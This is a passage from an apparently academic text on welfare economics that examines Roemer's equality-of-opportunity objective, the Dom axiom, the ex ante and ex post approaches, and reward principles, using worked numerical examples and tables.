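
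We can also picture the planner as choosing a policy φ and guaranteeing everyone at rank p an outcome of at least l(p), whatever their type. The guarantee l(p) then can't exceed v_t(p, φ) for any type t. Because Γ is increasing, she raises each guarantee to the lowest outcome at that rank, so the schedule of guarantees becomes the lower envelope.

The envelope never slopes downwards. The type with the lowest outcome at the 60th centile does no better at the 50th, so the lowest outcome at the 50th centile cannot be higher. The envelope therefore lists, from poorest to richest, the incomes of an imaginary population in which the person at each rank earns what the worst-off type at that rank earns. Any ordinary welfare function that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto can serve as Γ if the planner applies it to this population instead of the real one. A utilitarian function gives the mean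 of mins, and a prioritarian function gives an objective that favours low ranks. Betts and Roemer in effect used a prioritarian Γ in their study of schools by averaging the logarithms of wages.

### The axiom Dom

Roemer's general objective would be arbitrary if he had simply assumed that only the envelope matters. He defends it with an axiom called Dom, which restricts how a planner may rank any two policies φ and ψ:

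1. She may rank φ above ψ only if L(p, φ) is higher than L(p, ψ) at some ranks.
2. She may rank φ and ψ as equally good only if their envelopes coincide, or if L(p, φ) is higher at some ranks and L(p, ψ) is higher at others.

"Some ranks" means a set of ranks that contains a positive share of each type, since a single point on the scale from 0 to 1 contains nobody.

The condition on preferences excludes the utilitarian planner. In the earlier example, she prefers policy 1 to policy 3. Under policy 1, type A has 2, 4 and 6 at the three ranks and type B has 10, 14 and 18. Under policy 3, both types have 4, 7 and 10. The worst-off people at every rank do worse under policy 1. Its only advantage is that members of B get more than members of A who tried just as hard, so a planner who chooses it for that reason is not compensating A.

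The condition on ties excludes the maximin planner. Suppose the hardest-working members of A received 9 instead of 6 under policy 1 and nothing else changed. They would then have 9 less than members of B who made the same degree of effort, instead of 12 less. The maximin planner is indifferent to this change because the lowest outcome in society is still 2. Roemer's axiom requires her to prefer it, because the worst-off people at one rank of effort gain and those at the other ranks lose nothing. She may be indifferent only when gains at some ranks balance losses at others, or when the lowest outcome at every rank stays the same.

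Van de gaer's min of means can also violate Dom, because one type's average may rise while the lowest outcome falls at every rank. The criterion bases compensation on the prospects of whole types, and *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Equality of Opportunity* (2013) shows that this is incompatible with compensation among people who made the same effort.

### Why Dom leads to an increasing Γ

Roemer proves that a ranking satisfies Dom if and only if an increasing Γ represents it, meaning that the planner ranks one policy above another whenever the first policy's envelope has the higher Γ. The proof assumes that she can compare any two policies and that if she ranks φ above ψ and ψ above χ, she also ranks φ above χ.

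A planner who accepts Dom must treat two policies with the same envelope as equally good, because the condition on preferences rules out putting either above the other. Her ranking therefore depends only on the envelope. If φ has a higher envelope than ψ at some ranks and a lower one at none, she cannot put ψ above φ, because there is no rank at which the worst-off do better under ψ. The condition on ties rules out ranking them equally, so she puts φ above ψ. If she numbers the policies from worst to best and gives equally good policies the same number, the number is an increasing function Γ of the envelope.

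Conversely, suppose a planner ranks policies by an increasing Γ. If φ scores more than ψ, φ's envelope cannot be at or below ψ's at every rank, because φ would then score no more than ψ. If the two scores are equal, neither envelope can be higher at some ranks and lower at none, because the scores would then differ. The ranking therefore satisfies both conditions in Dom.

Any ranking of a finite list of policies can be reproduced by giving each policy a number. When policies vary continuously, as tax rates do, a ranking can satisfy Dom even though no real numbers reproduce it. For example, a planner might compare envelopes at the lowest rank and look at a higher rank only to break a tie. With two ranks, she puts (5, 9) above (5, 8), and (5.01, 5.01) above both. To reproduce her ranking, each possible outcome at the low rank would need its own interval of the number line, to hold the scores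 for different outcomes at the high rank. Each interval would contain a fraction that is in no other interval, but there are more possible outcomes at the low rank than there are fractions, so no such scores exist.

Excluding planners like her requires adding the axiom of continuity, under which tiny changes in outcomes cannot reverse a strict preference. Wienand and colleagues assume continuity from the start to obtain a numerical welfare function for their own ranking of societies.

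### What the theorem decides

Policies 1 to 4 from the earlier example have the lower envelopes (2, 4, 6), (5, 6, 7), (4, 7, 10) and (1, 5, 9). Policy 3 beats policies 1 and 4 at every rank, so it scores higher than both under every increasing Γ. Policy 2 beats policy 1 in the same way. The envelopes cross for policies 2 and 3, 2 and 4, and 1 and 4, so the ranking of each pair depends on Γ. Dom permits five of the 24 strict orders of the four policies, and all five rank policy 2 or policy 3 first.

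The table uses Hild and Voorhoeve's figures for American workers in 1999, with education as the measure of effort. It gives the lowest income of any racial group at each level of education, first without transfers and then under the transfers that the maximin planner and Roemer's planner chose.

| Education | No transfers | White workers pay $501 | White workers pay $1,940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high-school degree | $11,948 | $14,384 | $12,945 |
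| High-school degree | $19,934 | $21,454 | $21,882 |
| College, no degree | $22,330 | $23,585 | $25,990 |
| Associate degree | $28,769 | $30,024 | $30,176 |
| Bachelor's degree or more | $42,361 | $44,797 | $52,268 |

Both schemes raise the lowest income at every level, so a planner who accepts Dom must prefer either of them to no transfers, whatever she thinks a degree should be worth. Compared with the larger tax, the smaller one is better for workers without a high-school degree and worse for the worst-off group at each of the other four levels.

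If she weights each level by its share of workers, as in Roemer's objective, the lowest incomes average about $27,000 under the smaller tax and $29,300 under the larger one. To prefer the smaller tax, she would have to count a dollar for the least educated nearly eleven times as much as a dollar for the worst-off group at any other level. Many egalitarians would give the least educated some extra weight, but probably few would give them that much.

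Γ must be increasing but is otherwise almost unrestricted, and it need not give extra weight to people at low ranks. A planner who gives the high rank eight times the weight of each of the others prefers policy 4, with its envelope of 1, 5 and 9, to policy 2, with 5, 6 and 7. Her ranking satisfies Dom even though policy 4 leaves the poorest people with a fifth of what they would have under policy 2.

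In his reply to Roemer, *Equal Opportunity, Reward and Respect for Preferences*, Fleurbaey (2012) raises the concern that a social criterion may be too harsh on people who fail to make good use of their opportunities. Dom does not prevent this. Roemer's amended theory can reduce the harshness only through the choice of Γ, for example among the power means Γ_ρ, which differ in how much inequality between ranks they tolerate.

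### Gains above the envelope

A planner who accepts Dom ignores gains to anyone above the envelope. Suppose a hospital could reorganise its clinics at no cost so that graduates lived a year longer and nobody else was affected. If graduates already live longer than other people at every rank, the envelope does not change, and the planner must be indifferent to the reorganisation. The planner must also be indifferent under every Γ, because policies with the same envelope receive the same score.

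This is a familiar problem with maximin, which ignores gains to everyone except the worst-off person. The usual remedy is leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Hild and Voorhoeve's test of opportunity dominance applies leximin at each level of effort, a rule they call conditional leximin. The test therefore rejects the income cap to which Roemer's planner was indifferent.

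Roemer's axiom considers only the lowest outcome at each rank. This simplification is very useful to a planner who wants a function to maximise, because no real-valued function can represent conditional leximin, for the same reason that none could represent the planner who looked at a higher rank only to break a tie.

How much she gives up in exchange depends on what her policies can do. In the example with transfers based only on race, Hild and Voorhoeve show that maximin and leximin leave her with the same set of undominated policies, which are those under which every race is the worst off at some level of education. They prove it in two steps:

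- If some race is not the worst off at any level, the government can take a little money from it and pay everyone else more. The lowest income then rises at every level, so the original policy was dominated. This was the position of white workers before any transfers.
- If every race is the worst off somewhere, any other use of the same budget must give at least one race less. That lowers the lowest income at the level where this race was the worst off, so the new policy does not dominate the old one.

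The second step also rules out ties like the one in the hospital example. Once every race is the worst off somewhere, no other affordable policy has the same envelope, so a planner who has found the best policy for her Γ does not need to consider the second-lowest incomes. The result makes precise Roemer's expectation that the curves of different types will cross under the best policy.

The proof works because money that one group gives up can always go to another. Years of life and exam results can't be transferred this way. A hospital that treats graduates less well adds years to other people's lives only if it can move staff or equipment to them. In health and education, improvements that help only an advantaged type may well be available, and a ministry that used Roemer's objective would have no reason to adopt them. In practice, the ministry can easily settle ties by looking at the next-lowest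 type, although no single formula captures the whole procedure.

A more serious difficulty is that Dom and leximin can both favour waste. Suppose the government set every worker's income one dollar above the lowest income of any race at that worker's level of education, and threw away the rest. If nobody changed how much they worked or studied, average income would fall from $30,469 to $25,234. But the lowest income at every level would rise by a dollar, so a planner who accepts Dom must prefer this policy to leaving incomes as they are, and so must one who uses conditional leximin. She would not choose it if she could spend the confiscated money on poorer workers, because that would raise the envelope much further. She must still judge the wasteful policy better than none, and a government with few options might have to act on that judgement.

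### How much does the axiom assume?

Dom combines the compensation principle with absolute priority for the worse off. Under the compensation principle, inequality due to circumstances should disappear, so a planner should compare people who made the same degree of effort and narrow the gaps between them. The principle leaves open how much the better off may lose to help the worse off.

A planner can pursue compensation without giving absolute priority to the worse-off type. Suppose that at each rank she gives three-quarters of the weight to the type with the lower outcome and one-quarter to the other, and then averages over ranks. She approves of every transfer that narrows a gap between people at the same rank, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. But she gives policy 1 a score of 6.5 and policy 2 a score of 6, even though the lower outcome is higher under policy 2 at all three ranks,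 so she violates the condition on preferences. Most people would say that she cares about compensating for circumstances, but she also thinks that a large enough gain to type B can outweigh a loss to type A.

Wienand and colleagues' ranking departs from Dom in a similar way. Their planner compares the income distributions of whole types. One of their axioms, strict Pareto, requires her to prefer a society in which one type has a better distribution and no type has a worse one, even if the type that gains is already the richest. No single axiom contains their formula for social welfare, which they derive by combining strict Pareto with other axioms, including aversion to inequality between types.

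Roemer's theorem adds much less to its premise. Both conditions in Dom refer only to the lower envelope, so it is unsurprising that every ranking that satisfies them depends only on the envelope. The other property of Γ, that it is increasing, comes almost word for word from the condition on ties. The proof gives no new reason to believe that only the worst-off type at each rank should count, so a reader who doubts this is disagreeing with the axiom.

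The theorem is more useful for classifying disagreements. Two planners who both accept Dom can disagree only about policies whose envelopes cross, and so about how much to care about people at one degree of effort compared with another. Hild and Voorhoeve wanted to keep that question separate from equality of opportunity, and Roemer's amended theory does so.

Someone who rejects Dom, on the other hand, disagrees with Roemer about compensation itself. To persuade her, Roemer would have to argue that if two people made the same effort, any gain to the worse off, however small, outweighs any loss to the better off that still leaves the better off at least as well off as the other. His appeal to solidarity gives society a reason to help the person with worse circumstances, but not obviously a reason to do so however much the other person loses. A prioritarian who puts great but limited weight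 on the disadvantaged could also claim to show solidarity.

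## Should people be compared at equal effort, or types by their average prospects?

A planner can give priority to the disadvantaged without accepting Dom. She might try to improve the average prospects of the type whose prospects are worst, without asking which of its members gain. Economists call this the ex ante approach, because the planner evaluates a type's position before anyone knows how much effort its members will make. Roemer's approach is ex post, because the planner compares the outcomes of people who made the same degree of effort. She can use either approach at any time.

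Each approach has its own version of the compensation principle. Under ex post compensation, narrowing the gap between two people who made the same effort in different circumstances is an improvement if nothing else changes. Under ex ante compensation, narrowing the gap between an advantaged and a disadvantaged type is an improvement, even if the person who loses and the person who gains made different efforts.

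### Averaging first or last

Van de gaer's objective is the min of means,

min_t ∫₀¹ v_t(p, φ) dp,

and Roemer's is the mean of mins,

∫₀¹ min_t v_t(p, φ) dp.

The formulas differ only in the order of the two operations. Van de gaer's planner averages each type's outcomes over all ranks and then takes the lowest average, whereas Roemer's planner takes the lowest outcome at each rank and then averages over ranks. The table applies both formulas to the four policies from the earlier example.

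| Policy | Average of type A | Average of type B | Min of means | Mean of mins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The two planners disagree only about policy 4, under which the members of A have 1, 5 and 18 and those of B have 7, 8 and 9. Van de gaer's planner prefers this policy to all the others because both types average 8. Roemer's planner prefers policy 3, which gives both types 4, 7 and 10, because the worse-off person at each rank has more than under policy 4, where the lower values are 1, 5 and 9.

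The choice of policy 4 over policy 3 violates Dom. Any increasing Γ ranks these two policies the other way round, which is why Roemer could prove in 2012 that no increasing Γ represents the min of means. Dropping the requirement that Γ be increasing would not help. Suppose A had 2, 4 and 18 and every member of B had 6. The lower envelope would be 2, 4 and 6, as under policy 1, but the min of means would be 6 instead of 4, so Van de gaer's planner uses information that the envelope does not contain.

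In 2002 Roemer had no strong preference between the min of means and his own objective, but in 2012 he argued that a generalisation of his own proposal was the most satisfactory approach. A planner who accepts Dom has to reject the min of means, however convenient it is.

### When the two objectives agree

The mean of mins cannot exceed the min of means. At each rank, the lowest outcome is no higher than any given type's outcome, so the average of the lowest outcomes is no higher than any type's average. The two numbers are equal only if a single type has the lowest outcome, or ties for it, at every rank. This was the case in the study of income taxes, so both objectives would have led to the same tax rates.

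The two objectives rank policies differently when a planner can transfer money between types until their curves cross. Suppose types A and B are the same size, and the planner can take a lump sum from each member of B and give it to a member of A. The transfer wastes no money and doesn't change how hard anyone works.

| Lump sum | Type A (low, middle, high rank) | Type B (low, middle, high rank) | Mean of mins | Min of means |
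|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 8, 12 | 6, 12, 30 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6, 10, 14 | 4, 10, 28 | 9.33 | 10 |
| 4 | 8, 12, 16 | 2, 8, 26 | 8.67 | 12 |

Before the transfer, A's members earn 2, 4 and 18 less than B's at the three ranks. Roemer's planner chooses a lump sum of 2, which closes the median gap of 4. Van de gaer's planner chooses 4, which closes the average gap of 8. The average gap is large because the hardest-working members of B earn so much, and closing it takes two-thirds of the income of B's members at the low rank.

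This example favours Roemer, but his rule has an awkward consequence when types differ in size. Suppose the planner gives every member of a type one dollar and charges the whole population equally. If the type makes up a tenth of the population, everyone pays 10 cents. The dollar raises the envelope at the ranks where this type is worst off, and the charge lowers it by 10 cents at every rank. The transfer therefore raises the mean of mins if the type is worst off at more than a tenth of the ranks. At the best policy of this kind, each type is worst off at a share of ranks equal to its share of the population.

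So with two types, a minority of 10% ends up ahead of the majority at 90% of the ranks. Much the same happens in Hild and Voorhoeve's example, where Roemer's planner gives each black worker $9,907. Van de gaer's planner would stop when the averages were equal, whatever the sizes of the types. Someone who thinks equal opportunity is a relation between groups may well find that fairer.

### The two kinds of compensation conflict

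Economists at first treated the two approaches as variants of one idea, until Marc Fleurbaey and Vito Peragine proved in *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Equality of Opportunity* that the two principles of compensation are incompatible. Ramos and Van de gaer illustrate the conflict with an example of four types and two levels of effort, with the same number of people in each combination.

| Type | Before: low effort | Before: high effort | After: low effort | After: high effort |
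|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 7 | 30 |
| 4 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 24 |

Type 1 is better off than type 2 at both levels of effort, and the change widens the gap by giving 1 more to a member of type 1 and taking 1 from a member of type 2. Type 3 is also better off than type 4 at both levels, and the change widens that gap too. An ex ante planner must conclude that the change makes society worse.

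An ex post planner compares people within each column. At high effort, type 1 rises from 20 to 21 while type 4 falls from 25 to 24. At low effort, type 3 rises from 6 to 7 while type 2 falls from 10 to 9. Both gaps narrow, so she must conclude that the same change makes society better.

The conflict arises because the curves cross. Types 3 and 4 do better than types 1 and 2 at high effort and worse at low effort, so a transfer that reduces inequality within a column can increase it between types. All the gains and losses in the example are equal, so even planners who approve only of transfers in which nothing is lost will disagree.

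Fleurbaey and Peragine proved their result for a very cautious ex ante principle. It applies only if the advantaged type has better circumstances and receives more resources from the government at every level of effort than the other type receives at any level. Even then, compensating people at equal effort sometimes requires giving the advantaged type still more at the other's expense, which one might expect everyone to oppose.

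Roemer's objective avoids the contradiction because it ranks the two states in the example equally. The lowest outcomes are 1 at low effort and 15 at high effort both before and after the change, so the mean of mins stays at 8. More generally, his planner never ranks two states in the opposite order to either principle, because narrowing a gap at one rank cannot lower the envelope there, and giving more to a type that is already ahead at every rank cannot raise it. But she is often indifferent where the principles require a strict preference, because she ignores anyone above the envelope. Van de gaer's planner rejects the change in the example because the min of means falls from 12.5 to 12.

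### Compensation and neutrality about effort

Van de gaer's planner is also neutral about inequality within a type, since only the type's average matters to her. Economists call this principle utilitarian reward. It conflicts with ex post compensation, although it seems to fit well with compensation because people in the same type have the same circumstances, and any inequality between them seems to be due to effort. A small example shows the conflict.

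Suppose a society holds people responsible for choosing between farming and factory work. At first, members of type A earn 8 as farmers and 7 in the factory, while members of type B earn 6 as farmers and 9 in the factory. Half of each type farms and the other half works in the factory. A reform then gives every farmer 7 and every factory worker 8.

| | Farming | Factory work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
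| Type A before | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Type B before | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Both types after | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |

Since neither type's average changes, a planner who accepts utilitarian reward must be indifferent to the reform. A planner who accepts ex post compensation must welcome it, because people who made the same choice now earn the same. Measuring effort by rank does not remove the conflict. Type A would then earn 7 at the low rank and 8 at the high rank from the start, and the reform would still close a gap of 1 at each rank without changing either average.

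The two approaches can also lead to opposite judgments of the same policy. In another example from Ramos and Van de gaer, type A has 5 at low effort and 30 at high effort, and type B has 10 and 20. With groups of equal size, suppose a policy changes these to 6 and 28 for A, and 9 and 21 for B. The gap between the types narrows at both effort levels, so an ex post planner approves. But A's average falls from 17.5 to 17 while B's stays at 15, so a planner who accepts utilitarian reward must object.

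Liberal reward, the main rival to utilitarian reward, holds that members of the same type should receive equal transfers. It also conflicts with ex post compensation. Fleurbaey and Peragine trace both conflicts to the ex ante perspective. They formulate a minimal principle of reward, weaker than both utilitarian and liberal reward, which requires only that a planner comparing two members of the same type should not give absolute priority to the one who receives more resources. Even this principle conflicts with their main version of ex post compensation, under which any gain to the worse off of two people at the same effort justifies any loss to the better off that does not reverse their order.

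This last conflict disappears if the planner approves only of even transfers between people who made the same effort. An ordinary prioritarian function, which gives the worse off extra but finite weight, then satisfies both requirements. The conflict with full utilitarian reward remains, because the reform of farm and factory pay consists of even transfers.

### Two families of welfare functions

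A planner can use either approach without giving absolute priority to the worst-off type. If she accepts utilitarian reward, two states in which each type has the same average must be equally good, so she needs to rank only lists of averages. If she ranks those lists by continuous and separable judgements, and treats everyone's type alike, she arrives at a function of the form

Σ_t f_t g(μ_t(φ)),

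where μ_t(φ) is the average outcome of type t under policy φ, f_t is its share of the population, and g is an increasing function. Ex ante compensation requires g to be concave, which means that each further unit of average outcome adds less to the total than the one before. A gain to a poor type then counts for more than the same gain to a rich one.

A planner who accepts ex post compensation cannot also accept utilitarian reward, but she can keep a weaker form of it. She is neutral about inequality between ranks when types no longer matter, that is, when everyone at the same rank has the same outcome. She can reach this situation in thought by replacing the unequal outcomes at each rank with a single outcome that she judges to be just as good. Using an increasing, concave function h, she calculates this equivalent outcome at each rank and averages the results:

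∫₀¹ h⁻¹( Σ_t f_t h(v_t(p, φ)) ) dp.

If h is the logarithm, farmers who earn 8 and 6 are equivalent to farmers who all earn about 6.93, and factory workers who earn 7 and 9 are equivalent to workers who all earn about 7.94. The reform raises the average of these two figures from 7.43 to 7.5, so this planner approves, as ex post compensation requires.

The more concave the function, the more weight the planner gives to the lowest values. In the limit, the first family of functions ranks policies by the lowest average, as Van de gaer does. In the second family, the equivalent outcome at each rank approaches the lowest outcome at that rank, as in Roemer's objective. The table shows how the four policies' scores change as the functions become more concave. The ex ante scores are also equivalent outcomes, so all the numbers are on the same scale.

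| Planner | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aversion to inequality between types | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Ex ante, logarithm | 7.48 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Ex post, logarithm | 7.45 | 6 | 7 | 7.23 |
| Ex ante, −1/x | 6.22 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Ex post, −1/x | 6.19 | 6 | 7 | 6.63 |
| Min of means | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Mean of mins | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

With no aversion to inequality between types, both planners are utilitarians and choose policy 1. As they become more averse, the ex ante planner moves to policy 4 and stays there, because the two types have the same average under it, so she sees no inequality. The ex post planner eventually moves to policy 3. Greater aversion to inequality therefore does not make the two planners agree.

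Ooghe and colleagues had characterised the two limiting rules in 2007. They explained Roemer's ranking by a concern to compensate people for factors outside their responsibility, and Van de gaer's by a concern to equalise people's opportunity sets. Their axioms already included versions of ex post and ex ante compensation, but they aimed to derive rules from the axioms rather than to prove that the axioms conflict.

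Later theorists have mostly treated the two approaches separately. *An axiomatic approach to the measurement of inequality of opportunity* (2026) concerns measures of inequality rather than welfare functions. It sets out basic axioms for any relative measure, then adds separate axioms for the ex ante and ex post perspectives and characterises a class of measures for each. Moramarco, Palmisano and Peragine (2026), in *Inequality of Opportunity in a Multiperiod Framework*, let both circumstances and effort change over time, and also define a separate fair distribution for each view. But the two approaches are less distinct than the impossibility theorem suggests. Fleurbaey, Peragine and Ramos (2017), in *Ex Post Inequality of Opportunity Comparisons*, derived most of their ex post criteria from properties that seemed to be ex ante.

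### What each approach demands of the data

The ex ante approach is much easier to apply. A researcher who knows people's incomes and their parents' education can calculate the average income of each type without deciding what counts as effort. To compare people ex post, she must either observe effort or accept assumptions such as Roemer's.

A researcher who compares people at equal effort also needs larger samples. Suppose two types have the same income distribution in the population. In a sample, chance will put one type slightly ahead at some ranks and the other ahead at others. If she takes the lower income at each rank, she treats all these chance gaps as disadvantage, whereas they partly cancel out in the two types' averages. Her estimate of the mean of mins will therefore tend to be too low, especially if she divides a small sample into many types.

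Many empirical researchers motivate their work with ex post arguments and then use ex ante measures. Ramos and Van de gaer (2017), in *Is inequality of opportunity robust to the measurement approach?*, tested whether the choice of approach matters, using survey data for most European countries in 2005 and 2011. It substantially affected how countries ranked. They also found significant negative effects of inequality of opportunity on economic growth only with some of the ex ante measures. So researchers cannot treat an ex ante estimate as a substitute for an ex post one.

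### Which approach fits the ideal?

Fleurbaey and Peragine give priority to ex post compensation. They observe that theorists of equal opportunity generally consider it achieved only when everyone who made the same effort has equal success. They suspect that the ex ante principle is misleading, because it looks like another expression of this ideal but leads away from it. Policy 4 supports their view. A member of A who made little effort has 1, while a member of B who made no more effort has 7. A's hardest workers have 18, but that does not help her.

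An ex ante egalitarian can answer that this begs the question, since she takes equal opportunity to mean that people start with equally good prospects, not that equal effort brings equal success. Some economists tried to develop this idea by comparing sets of options. In 1996 Laurence Kranich proposed a rule for two people, under which opportunities are more equal the smaller the difference between the number of options each person has (described in Ferreira and Peragine 2015). In 2002 Roemer complained that this literature was too abstract and that, as far as he knew, it had led to no empirical work on policy. The min of means is far easier to use, because it reduces a type's prospects to one number.

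Few parents who did not know how hard their child would work would be indifferent between A's prospects of 1, 5 and 18 and B's of 7, 8 and 9, although both average 8. An ex ante planner can account for this by valuing a type's prospects with the average logarithm instead of the plain average. A's prospects under policy 4 are then worth the same as a certain 4.5, while both types' prospects under policy 3 are worth about 6.5, so she also chooses policy 3. The objection to policy 4 is therefore partly an objection to neutrality about inequality within types, and an ex ante planner can give up that neutrality.

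The ex ante approach is most plausible before people have made any effort. A ministry that funds nursery schools cannot compare children who try equally hard, because it does not yet know how hard each child will try. It can still ask whether children from poor families will do as well on average as other children. Roemer's planner would reply that she can predict the outcome at each effort rank without knowing who will occupy it.

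Her prediction matters morally only if people at the same rank make the same effort. If most inequality within types is due to luck, the person at the bottom of A and the person at the bottom of B are equally unlucky rather than equally idle, so it is harder to justify compensating one to match the other as a reward for equal effort. But the ex ante planner also loses her reason to be neutral about inequality within types, since a person who has 1 because of bad luck is no more responsible for it than for her parents' education.

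## How much of the inequality that effort produces should remain?

Compensation alone cannot determine how unequal a society should be. Policy 2 gives both types outcomes of 5, 6 and 7, and policy 3 gives both types 4, 7 and 10. Neither leaves a gap between types to compensate, but a welfare function must still assign each policy a value. It therefore also needs a reward principle, a rule for how much people in the same circumstances may gain or lose by their effort.

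### Utilitarian and liberal reward

Van de gaer's planner accepts utilitarian reward, so she is indifferent to inequality within a type. Liberal reward gives every member of a type the same transfer, because its supporters hold that a government should redistribute only to offset circumstances.

Fleurbaey illustrates the liberal idea with people who have equal abilities but unequal inheritances. The inheritances are the only unfair difference between them, so a liberal planner equalises those and leaves earnings alone. Suppose half the people inherit 20 and the rest inherit nothing. In each of these groups, half work short hours and earn 20, and half work long hours and earn 40. Sharing out the inheritances gives everyone 10, so people who work short hours end up with 30 and people who work long hours with 50. A planner who accepts utilitarian reward would be equally content with this result,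 with 40 for everyone, or with 20 for people who work one length of hours and 60 for people who work the other.

The utilitarian planner can also treat people of the same type very unequally. Suppose two pupils from similar homes share ten hours of tutoring, and a pupil's exam score is the square root of the hours received, doubled for the more diligent pupil. Equal shares would give scores of 2.24 and 4.47, a total of 6.71. The planner gives the less diligent pupil two hours and the other eight, because this raises the total to 7.07. Her aim is a higher total, not to reward diligence, so she would give the less diligent pupil the larger share if tutoring did more for that pupil.

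The liberal principle is harder to combine with other values than it looks. Anne and Paul have the same circumstances, and the market would give Anne 10 and Paul 90. A proposed policy would give Anne 94 and Paul 10. A liberal planner would surely reject it, since it almost reverses their earnings for the sake of 4 more in total. But suppose she also accepts weak Pareto for incomes, so that a state in which everyone has more is better, and applies both principles across different societies. Then she has to reason as follows:

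1. Anne with 94 and Paul with 10 is better than 93 and 9 in a second society, where the market itself would give them 93 and 9. Both have more.
2. In that second society, 93 and 9 is better than 11 and 91. The total is the same, and only the first division leaves market incomes alone.
3. In turn, 11 and 91 in the second society is better than 10 and 90 in the first, because both have more.

She must conclude that the policy is an improvement. The same steps work for any two divisions with different totals, so she has to maximise total income, as a utilitarian would, and can use liberal reward only to break ties between equal totals. She can avoid this result by rejecting the first and third steps, which compare societies with different market incomes. She can then rank only the policies open to one society, whose market incomes are fixed.

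### From averaging to a family of objectives

Roemer averaged over ranks in his 1998 book, but by 2012 he left the choice of Γ open and relied on a separate theory to limit inequality between ranks. Cohen had argued for such a limit because, in his view, very large differences in wealth destroy community even when everyone has the same opportunities.

Among the possible functions, Roemer singles out the power means,

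Γ_ρ(φ) = ( ∫₀¹ L(p, φ)^ρ dp )^(1/ρ),

where ρ is at most 1. At ρ = 1 this is the mean of mins. At ρ = 0, where the formula breaks down, its limit is the geometric mean, which ranks policies by the average logarithm of the lowest outcomes, as Betts and Roemer did for schools. As ρ falls without limit, Γ_ρ approaches the lowest point of the envelope, so the planner becomes an ordinary maximin planner. The table gives the scores of the four policies.

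| ρ | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 0 | 3.63 | 5.94 | 6.54 | 3.56 |
| −1 | 3.27 | 5.89 | 6.09 | 2.29 |
| −2 | 2.97 | 5.83 | 5.68 | 1.69 |
| Limit | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Policy 3 is best when ρ is above about −1.5, and policy 2 is best below that. The parameter ρ sets how much more a small gain counts for someone with a low outcome than for someone with a high one. At ρ = 0, a dollar for someone at 4 counts two and a half times as much as a dollar for someone at 10. At ρ = −1 it counts about six times as much, and at ρ = −2 nearly sixteen times.

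Except at ρ = 1 and in the limit, the choice also depends on where zero is set on the outcome scale. Suppose the planner left out 10 in public services that every person receives. Adding it raises the envelopes to 15, 16 and 17 under policy 2 and to 14, 17 and 20 under policy 3, and at ρ = −2 she then prefers policy 3. A planner who picks a value for ρ must therefore also decide which level of the outcome counts as zero.

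In the ex ante approach, Wienand and colleagues value each type's prospects by the expected value of a function u of income. The shape of u governs aversion to inequality within a type, and they use a separate parameter for inequality between types.

### Taxing ambition

Roemer's example of an income tax shows how the choice of ρ affects policy. People differ in ambition, γ, and earn the same wage for each hour. Someone who earns y before tax bears a cost of y²/(2γ) from working, so a more ambitious person finds the same work less burdensome. With a tax at rate a, that person does best by earning

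y = (1 − a)γ.

The government shares its revenue equally, so everyone receives a(1 − a)γ̄, where γ̄ is average ambition in the whole population. The outcome is income after tax, plus this transfer, minus the cost of working:

v = (1 − a)²γ/2 + a(1 − a)γ̄.

Suppose one type has the lowest ambition at every rank. All types face the same tax, so this type's curve is the envelope. At ρ = 1, the planner maximises its average outcome, which the formula gives if γ¹, the type's average ambition, takes the place of γ. The best rate is the one at which a small increase in the tax no longer changes this average:

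(1 − 2a)γ̄ − (1 − a)γ¹ = 0, so a = (γ̄ − γ¹) / (2γ̄ − γ¹).

If the worst-off type is half as ambitious as the average person, the rate is one third. If everyone belongs to the same type, γ¹ equals γ̄ and the rate is zero, however unequal incomes are.

A planner with a lower ρ gives more weight to the least ambitious members of the type. Some may have almost no ambition and live on the transfer alone, and in the limit she cares only about them. She then maximises a(1 − a), so the rate approaches one half. A rate above one half would shrink the transfer because people would work so much less. The next table adds invented distributions of ambition. In the first case, ambition in the worst-off type is spread evenly from zero to the population average. In the second, the whole population is one type, with ambition spread evenly from zero to twice the average.

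| ρ | Best tax rate, worst-off type half as ambitious | Best tax rate, single type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0 |
| 0 | 36% | 20% |
| −1 | 37% | 28% |
| −2 | 39% | 33% |
| Limit | 50% | 50% |

The tax rate hardly depends on ρ when circumstances matter a great deal, unless ρ is very low. When circumstances do not matter at all, ρ alone determines the rate, and a planner can justify a tax of 20% or 33% although nobody is disadvantaged by birth. An advocate of liberal reward who held people responsible for their ambition would set the rate at zero in both cases, since everyone earns the same wage.

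### When compensation and liberal reward clash

Liberal reward is easy to combine with compensation if effort pays equally well for every type. Suppose people with a poor background, type A, would earn 10 with low effort and 20 with high effort, while type B would earn 30 and 40. Background adds 20 at both effort levels and high effort adds 10 for both types, so incomes are additively separable. The planner can give 20 to everyone who makes low effort and 30 to everyone who makes high effort. People who made the same effort then have the same income, and members of the same type receive the same transfer, which is 10 for A and −10 for B.

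The planner can also rank imperfect distributions in this case. She subtracts from each person's income the part due to effort, which is the person's market income minus the average for their type, and then applies an inequality-averse function to these adjusted incomes. Her ranking must take this form if it respects both principles and a few standard axioms. The axioms are that higher incomes are better, that small changes have small effects, and that adding the same amount to everyone's income doesn't change the ranking. They also require her to be indifferent when people at the same effort swap incomes and when members of the same type swap transfers.

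But the return to effort often depends on background. Suppose type B would earn 20 with low effort and 50 with high effort, so high effort adds 30 for B but only 10 for A. Full compensation requires the same reward for effort in both types, while liberal reward requires a reward of 10 for A and 30 for B. The table shows the results if the types and effort groups are all the same size and transfers do not affect work.

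| Distribution | A, low effort | A, high effort | B, low effort | B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market incomes | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Average at each effort | 15 | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| Equal transfers, same average for both types | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
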